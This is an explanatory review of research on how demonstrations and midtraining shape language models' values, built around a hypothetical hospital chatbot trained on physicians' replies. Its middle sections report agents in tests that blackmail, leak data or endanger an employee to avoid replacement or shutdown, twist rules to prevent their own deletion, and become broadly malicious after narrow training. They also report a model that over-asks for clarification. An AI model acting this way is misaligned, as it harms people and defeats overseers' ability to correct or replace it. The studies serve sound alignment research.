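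Zhou and colleagues used a smaller model to look for the reason. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their quality filters improved results by half a point on a six-point scale, compared with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Varied questions worked better than uniform ones, but adding more examples of the same sort made little difference. They also found that the model's loss on unseen examples was a poor guide to the quality of its answers, so they chose the final version by hand.

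If the hypothesis is right, the physicians' 80 replies would mostly select among the kinds of doctor the model has already read about. That would explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. The replies would also be least effective at teaching the physicians' most unusual qualities, since the model has read little that resembles them. Solaiman and Dennison gave a similar warning about cultures that are rare in the pretraining text.

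*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* gives evidence against the strong form of the claim. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a single task.

In this 2024 paper, the task-specific examples led to far better results on school maths and on questions that take several steps to answer. One thousand general examples had evidently not brought out everything the model could do, so the content of the examples matters as well as their style.

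Crowd workers may also overrate a model that has learned only style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate stronger chatbots such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and willingness to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing the difference. A patient could have the same trouble with the hospital's chatbot, since a warm, measured reply reads well even without sound judgement behind it.

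Zhou and colleagues included 13 training examples that showed the model declining a harmful or abusive request and explaining why. They then tested the model on 30 new sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten written with bad intentions, and it was more likely to fail when the intention was implied. The model had learned the style of a refusal, and sometimes when to refuse, but it lacked the judgement to recognise unstated bad intentions reliably.

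### Choosing who gets a kidney

A written reply mixes style, knowledge and values, so it is hard to tell which one training has changed. Asking only for a choice between two patients removes most of the style. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. In the simplest version, each patient's description gave their age, drinking habits and number of dependants.

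When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. The models disagreed with the majority more about dependants. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred those with more.

The models favored the same traits as most people, but differed more in how they weighed those traits against each other. In a second test, 289 people compared eight types of patient. They generally gave age more weight than drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had also had cancer. Many models gave drinking more weight than age. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other traits.

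The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their responses, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as an option, people used it much more often than any model did. Changing the wording, for instance to say that both patients deserved the kidney, made little difference for most models.

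Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on decisions by 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. They used 30 of each person's decisions for training, 3,960 in all, and the other ten for testing. The table compares the best of the four models with a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests and has had no training on text.

| System | Correct predictions, two options | Correct predictions, with a coin flip |
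|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning clearly moved the models' choices closer to people's. It also brought the weight they gave to drinking and dependants closer to the weight in the data. But the decision tree did equally well with only three facts about each patient, so the models could have matched people's choices this well without understanding the reasons for them. No system could have scored 100%, because people disagree and the prompt described the patients without saying who was deciding.

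The models were worse at matching people's coin flips. Before training, none of the four models chose to flip a coin. Afterwards, all of them did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not what makes them so. In the hospital example, a chatbot with the same flaw would say "this is a hard decision" about as often as the physicians do, but to the wrong patients.

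Only part of this carries over to the physicians' replies. The study's participants were not transplant doctors, and the cases left out nearly everything a doctor would want to know. The training data also differed. Each of the 3,960 examples trained the model on a short answer naming a patient, whereas only a few words of a 200-word reply to the woman on dialysis may show which option the physician favors. Eighty such replies contain far less evidence about how to weigh one value against another, but much more about how to talk to someone.

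### Lowering one value at a time

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models without written replies. They started from ten basic human values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement, benevolence and conformity. They then wrote 594 statements that someone with one of these values might make. Three small open models rated how strongly each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6.

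For each value in turn, the researchers changed all its ratings to 1, left the other nine values at the model's own ratings, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They also trained a control version on the same questions with no ratings changed. This comparison is better controlled than the one in PALMS because the two versions' training data differed only in the ratings for one value.

On statements that had not appeared in training, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. Nie and colleagues then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security would probably side with the writer, while someone who cares little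 about it would be more likely to side with the friend.

Their score is the increase in a model's probability of choosing the answer expected from someone who cares little about the value, minus the increase for the opposite answer, with half credit for a neutral answer. Moving 10 percentage points from the opposite answer to the expected one therefore scores 20. The three models' average scores were 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5. Two other training and steering methods, using the same statements and their opposites, had little effect or moved the models in the wrong direction.

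This is some of the better evidence that training can affect more than the answers in the data. The models were trained only on survey statements and numbers, yet their judgments of other people's quarrels shifted in the expected direction. The shift was modest, though, and depended on the value. Lowering security changed one model's score by 61, while lowering conformity did not produce the expected shift in any of the three models, even though the survey ratings for conformity had dropped as intended.

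Nie and colleagues traced much of this failure to wording. Three-quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "respect", while statements about most other values more often used words of action. They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements to switch the emphasis without changing the value, then retrained the models.

| Value and change of wording | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
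|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, restraint to action | −3.6 to 3.6 | −2.4 to 2.8 | −3.0 to 2.0 |
| Benevolence, action to restraint | 3.5 to −0.6 | 9.0 to 1.3 | 14.0 to 10.4 |
| Universalism, action to restraint | 3.6 to −0.2 | 8.2 to 2.2 | 14.6 to −11.8 |

Thus, wordings that a human reader would take to express the same value had quite different effects on the models. For example, a physician can show respect for a patient's wishes by holding back advice or by asking what she wants. If the finding extends to written replies, which nobody has shown, asking would carry over better than holding back.

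Raising a value was harder than lowering it, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly. The researchers also tested the models on text-based adventure games that award points for reaching goals. Lowering the value of achievement reduced the scores of all three models, but lowering the value of power had mixed effects. The power statements were mostly about legitimate influence and recognition, while the games recorded harmful power-seeking, so the two may have been largely unrelated.

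### How close the tests were to the training

Most of these experiments tested a model on material much like its training data. The kidney study used the same people, the same three attributes and the same question in training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues used different customers for the training and test sets, but all the prompts came through the same OpenAI service. In PALMS, 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the 80 training questions, but they shared the question-and-answer format and concerned the eight topics for which Solaiman and Dennison had written positions. One of the other six asked how to make classmates like you, and a training question asked how to be more likeable.

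Zhou and colleagues tested whether LIMA could handle kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data. Of 50 test prompts that they examined by hand, 43 had a training example in a related format, such as a letter or a request for advice. They added 13 more prompts of unfamiliar kinds to the other seven. LIMA failed on 20% of these 20 prompts, compared with 12% of the original 50, and gave excellent answers to 45% instead of 50%. These results are encouraging, but 20 prompts are too few to rule out a considerably larger drop. The Reddit posts in the survey experiment differed more from the training data than any test material in the other studies, and the effects on them were smaller and less reliable.

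The graders were often connected to the training as well. InstructGPT's main ratings came from the group of contractors who had supplied its training data, although a separate group who had supplied none preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Zhou and colleagues themselves graded the answers to the 50 prompts. GPT-4o used the researchers' scheme to label which answer to each Reddit post counted as caring about a value, and two people who checked 290 of those labels found them mostly reasonable.

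The PALMS raters worked from a guide to the positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written. This is a sensible way to test whether training moved a model where its developers wanted, but a high score means only that the answer fits the guide. Under the PALMS position on health, a reply that only told the woman on dialysis to speak to her doctor could score very well, though the three physicians might consider it a failure to answer her.

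## Experiments on whether demonstrated values carry over to new situations

When a patient writes about something that none of the 80 replies covers, the chatbot could extend them to her case in more than one way, because they fit more than one set of values. In 2025 and 2026, several teams studied how language models generalize from demonstrations in such cases, and whether explaining the demonstrations can steer them.

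### One set of preferences, two explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested whether demonstrated values carry over to new situations. Their demonstrations were chats in which an assistant stated its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Those tastes could come from valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or just liking cream cheese.

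Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that contained the same cheese preferences. One based them on a belief in affordability and the other on a fondness for American culture. A language model then wrote a large collection of documents discussing each specification, such as memos, blog posts and research reports. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each collection by having it predict the text, as in pretraining. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same cheese chats.

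The two copies adopted different values. The affordability copy preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the demonstrations contributed too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

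The physicians' replies can also be read in two ways. They might ask the woman on dialysis what she hopes for because the decision is hers, or because patients who talk about their hopes often decide to continue. If a man who has calmly decided to stop chemotherapy writes to a chatbot about it, a chatbot that learned the first reason would help him plan, while one that learned the second would try to change his mind.

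The cheese result is less reliable than it first appears. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese, so they calculated

[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

where T is how strongly a model shows the value. The result is positive only if the documents have more effect on a model that also sees the demonstrations. Of the 12 results, for two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could not be told apart from zero. A Llama model showed the effect for America (0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04), and a Mistral model did the reverse (0.01 and 0.20). Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to rebuild some of the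 data and scoring, which may account for part of the inconsistency.

### Agents that learn they will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by leaking information or putting an employee in danger. The specification for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges in ordinary chat, with no tools and no threat to the model.

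For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on demonstrations without any documents. In one version, each demonstration included written reasoning before the answer. They took this approach from the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written policy before it responds. Baines and colleagues later reran the test on the models Li and colleagues released. The table shows how often the agents took a harmful action.

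| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, rerun | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The rerun largely confirms the original figures, but in Qwen3 the documents' advantage over reasoned demonstrations shrinks from seven percentage points to about three.

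That advantage also depends on the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. The hospital has 80 replies, well below the smallest number tested, so it is in the range where documents should help most, if the trend continues that far down.

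Li and colleagues also studied only one kind of misconduct and, as The Decoder points out, did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, they explained that for the agent tests they gave the documents to models that had already had chat training, which is not the order they recommend.

An experiment by Li and colleagues is also relevant to what the physicians might be asked to write. It compared three specifications based on the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with many detailed subrules, and the rules with an explanation of the values behind them. With either addition, the models took fewer harmful actions and less often twisted a rule to excuse misconduct, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible act that the rules required them to prevent. The table shows how often the models twisted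 rules in this way.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

A hospital could ask its physicians to write a few pages on why they answer as they do. These results suggest that the explanation may be useful even without exact weights.

### Correct answers, with and without reasons

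Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe similar work on Anthropic's own models. Three of the researchers had also worked on the midtraining study. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to distribution shift, because nearly all the safety training had used chat conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and a goal.

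The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and a model acting as judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. The training had surprisingly little effect, reducing average misconduct from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

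The team then had Claude write the answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model was trained only on the answers. The AI in the transcripts still declined, but it now spent more of its answer on its ethical obligations. The trained model's rate of misconduct fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every data set had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

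| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, correct behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, correct behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice data, the AI faces no temptation. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. A model trained on such conversations behaved better when it was tempted itself.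 It also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on near-copies of the tests. This is some of the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn a value from demonstrations and apply it in a different kind of situation.

Claude produced the advice data in stages:

1. It divided Anthropic's constitution, a written specification for Claude, into sections and invented a difficult situation for each.
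2. It drafted the user's message, then reviewed and improved it.
3. It wrote a first answer, under an instruction to follow the constitution.
4. It reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

Kutasov and colleagues removed steps to see which ones mattered. When they didn't improve the user's message, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite of the answer, it was 19%, close to the rate before any of this training. Nearly all the benefit came from the final rewrite. The title of the work suggests that this step helped by adding reasons, but it could also have changed the tone, caution or practical quality of the advice, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

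The transcripts behind the 15% result were mostly Claude's ordinary answers, filtered for good behaviour. A model has little to learn from text it would probably have written anyway. Correct answers from someone who writes and thinks differently might have changed the model more, even without stated reasons.

In both studies, models wrote the demonstrations, guided by a specification that a few people had written. No practising professional supplied the answers, so the results apply to physicians' replies only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on consistency, because a model working from one document will tend to give the same reasons each time, while three physicians may give different reasons for the same advice. The analogy is closer for the rewriting step, which resembles an expert correcting a draft. Physicians could correct a chatbot's drafts in less time than writing from scratch,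 but neither study measured whether their corrections would have the same effect.

### A few demonstrations against the documents

Real data sets contain exceptions, and Baines and colleagues tested how many it takes to undo the effect of midtraining. In the agent experiment, they replaced some of the roughly 10,000 demonstrations with answers that went against the specification. With 2% replaced, or about 200, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% replaced, it returned to its starting rate of 67%. The midtraining documents still helped, since a model trained without them went from 44% to 65% with 2% replaced. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were replaced.

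They also built a cleaner test around an invented shipping trade, in which a model assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work among qualified crews. Another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 demonstrations in which both principles led to the same crew. In later cases where the principles conflicted, the model given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given the other set chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

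Replacing 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle cut these figures to 13% and 46%. This shows that midtraining is brittle, as Baines and colleagues say, but the other 8,028 demonstrations contained no information about which principle should win, so the model was following the only ones that did. Most replies in the hospital's data would also fit several sets of values, and the few close calls might settle how the chatbot handles every conflict. This is useful if the physicians have thought hard about those replies together, but dangerous if one of the replies was written in a hurry. Two per cent of the hospital's 80 replies would be only one or two, although no one has tested sets that small.

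In conversation, the charter model with the 164 contrary demonstrations discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one without them. Asking the hospital's chatbot what it values would therefore be a poor check. A better check would be to give it cases where the values conflict and see what it advises.

Midtraining helped less with rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses that could decide a case. For the other two, charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described those clauses without worked examples. In a second setting, an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four rules made models use four other rules less, with use falling from 75% to 50% in the largest model. If this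 holds for prose, 80 replies that show some of a hospital's principles could make the chatbot follow the others less, including ones it had already learned from documents.

### Attempts at other companies

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes tests of both Anthropic methods on Gemini 3 Flash. It is an informal account, and only partly independent because Li commented on it. A larger Gemini model wrote and then revised advice conversations that showed a list of desired traits. The team tested the trained models in four quite different settings. In one, the model acted as a therapist while a second model played a client who tried to get it to agree with the client's delusions. Training on the conversations improved results in all four settings, by amounts ranging from mild to significant. Training on documents helped in most of them, but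 only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's other abilities. Like Kutasov and colleagues, the team found that the revision stage seemed to matter most.

They also ran into a problem that any small set of demonstrations could have. They wrote examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model began asking for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?". Similarly, if all 80 physicians' replies gently ask about a patient's hopes, the chatbot may do the same to someone who wants to know the clinic's opening hours. Google DeepMind found that mixing in ordinary chat data helped.

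OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that make good choices, and another copy on documents about AIs that make bad ones. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. After training in reasoning, however, their average scores as agents did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a copy trained on neither set. This is not a direct test of Li and colleagues' method, because the documents were stories about AIs rather than explanations of a specification, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed them. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning was aimed at preventing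 harm, while OpenAI's concerned maths, coding and similar tasks.

### Bad advice that spreads

Narrow demonstrations can also carry over much too widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), malicious answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

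*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to professional advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. Copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned in every field, while copies trained on correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

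Other researchers have seen the same effect in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

It is uncertain how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 harmless examples could reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* also describes a very fast recovery, but traces most of it to differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could still repeatedly make models misaligned and then reverse the change. Misalignment is also difficult to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially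 change the measured rate. Misalignment also spreads unevenly across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations before the narrow training could partly predict where it would do worse afterwards.

### Why some demonstrations spread further

Training Claude on 10,000 good transcripts barely improved its results on tests much like those transcripts, while training GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers about cars led it to suggest bank robbery. Some of this difference comes from how the models behaved before training. The Llama model gave no misaligned answers before its financial training, so its result on that test could only get worse. The training text also differed. A well-behaved model presumably assigns a much lower probability to harmful advice than to its own filtered answers, so fine-tuning on that advice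 changes it more.

Good demonstrations also carry over to new situations. The advice conversations improved Claude's conduct as an agent, and Google DeepMind's conversations did the same for Gemini. Outside imitation learning, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour beyond the fields used in training.

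*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an inference account that would explain much of this evidence. In this account, training examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them. Competent but harmful answers suggest a malicious author, and the model then answers other questions as that author would. A security course provides an innocent reason for writing the same code, so the code is weaker evidence of a malicious author. The cheese documents would work similarly by giving a reason for the preferences, as would ethical reasons stated in an answer.

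Evidence from inside the models gives this some support. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing a similar set of directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. But the question is not settled. Another explanation is that the spread is a by-product of training, because some of the weight changes that serve the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. Baines and colleagues' results with cheese were also less regular than the inference account would lead us to expect.

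If the inference account is right, the hospital's chatbot would learn from the 80 replies what sort of doctor writes them, including things the physicians never meant to show. A plausible-sounding mistake might then do more harm than an obvious one, and an editor is less likely to catch it. The risk from a few honest errors is probably small. Wang and colleagues found that the spread depended on the share of wrong answers in the data, and that human-written data caused this spread only in models already slightly misaligned or left slightly incoherent by training.

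## Studies of how far experts agree and whom they speak for

Language models wrote most of the demonstrations in the experiments on whether values carry over, but the hospital's demonstrations will come from three physicians. The physicians may disagree about what a good reply is, and even when they agree, their colleagues and patients may not share their view.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

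In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree about chatbots' replies in mental health. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales together and practising on examples. Working alone, each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

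The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

V_replies is the variance, or spread, in scores that arises because some replies are better than others. V_raters arises because some psychiatrists are stricter in general. V_rest covers everything else, such as a psychiatrist's dislike of one particular reply or a slip of attention. The coefficient would be 1 if all three psychiatrists always gave a reply the same score, and 0 if the scores depended only on who was rating and on chance. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

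| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| All scores pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Averaging cancels some of the differences between raters. If one rater has a coefficient of r, the average of k similar raters has a coefficient of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The right-hand column uses this formula with k = 3. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would take 9 psychiatrists like these on the pooled scores and 32 on boundaries, the scale for how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits.

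One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 for boundaries. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterward, the first psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, which few replies included. The colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

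The interviews also showed broader differences. The most lenient psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The strictest looked for cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of those philosophies.

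The boundaries scale supports this conclusion well, since the strict psychiatrist's rule accounts for the scores. The evidence on the other scales is weaker. Each philosophy had only one representative, so the study can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. The coefficient also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there is less real difference to detect, and the average deviation among the three psychiatrists was only about half a point.

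The harm scales are hard to interpret. The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest scores on both, which the researchers take to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. But they describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would imply the opposite.

### Agreement on narrower questions

The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In another study, however, clinicians agreed fairly well about conversations on suicide, because they were answering a different kind of question. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six licensed clinicians judge 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians judging each one. The clinicians used a 30-item form to record, for example, whether the chatbot had clearly asked about suicidal thoughts or given details of a crisis service.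 Fixed rules turned their answers into ratings on five aspects of safety, and the worst item determined each rating.

Agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The three psychiatrists scored 0.15 on a version of the same measure. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians were unanimous on 75% of the ratings. When two of them differed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

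The form probably explains only part of the better agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Agreement is also easier when conversations vary a lot in quality, as these did, with 31% of ratings at best practice and 24% at high potential for harm. The result shows that clinicians can learn to apply one company's standard consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might have written a different one.

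Applying a clear standard may not require an expert. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis. Two raters with no clinical training answered them for 64 replies and reached a kappa (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.80. The clinicians had already made the difficult judgements. Under one question, for example, a reply is marked down for challenging a delusion, although treatment guidelines that Reese and colleagues cite encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate such beliefs. The people who wrote the question had decided that a chatbot shouldn't challenge delusions, so the raters only had to notice whether a reply did.

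The same raters can also agree more about some qualities than others. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) recruited two people from a university counselling programme to code 60 replies to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the poster and 0.69 for how much it offered another way of seeing things. It fell to 0.40 for how far the reply endorsed the poster's view of events or of other people, though with so few replies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Comfort is fairly easy to spot in the text, but to detect endorsement a rater has to decide whether "that sounds really unfair" accepts the poster's account or only acknowledges a feeling.

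Experts may also disagree because they apply the same labels differently. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists sorted 50 cancer cases under four labels, including "supported" and "insufficient information". One matched the study's own labels every time, and the other matched them in 34 cases (68%). Chance alone would have produced about 28% agreement, so the second oncologist's kappa was 0.55, a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Of the 16 mismatches, 9 were among the 10 cases that the study had labelled "insufficient information". The researchers suggest that one oncologist may have applied the definitions strictly while the other drew on preferred practice. Oncologists often have to recommend something on incomplete information, so choosing "insufficient information" may go against their training.

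Writing criteria that experts can apply consistently takes a lot of work. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) held 11 rounds of review, discussion and trial scoring with clinicians to arrive at 22 criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers.

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it.

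Differing clinical philosophies could still explain the disagreement, because the 2.4% measures only whether a physician tends to say yes or no. A physician who puts patients' wishes first might fail a reply that presses a patient to continue dialysis and pass one that helps her stop. A colleague with the opposite priorities might do the reverse, and both could pass the same share of replies. Their disagreement would then fall within the 81.8%, which also includes plain inconsistency.

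Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that developers can address. When the patient's message lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the hospital can reduce it with little effort by telling all three physicians the woman's age, her other illnesses and what her kidney doctor has advised.

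### Fifty clinical dilemmas

Physicians who agree on whether a reply mentions a crisis line can still disagree on what a patient should do. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) examines the second kind of question with a set of 50 cases called VALUEPRISM. Each describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values. One case offers a choice between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will and discharging them. The researchers classified values under the four usual principles of medical ethics, including respect for the patient's autonomy.

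Twenty-five US physicians each chose between two recommendations in all 50 cases. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.24). In 24 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of the votes, and in a typical case the panel split about 18 to 7. The researchers built the cases to have no obvious answer, and physician reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidates, so these figures do not measure how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice.

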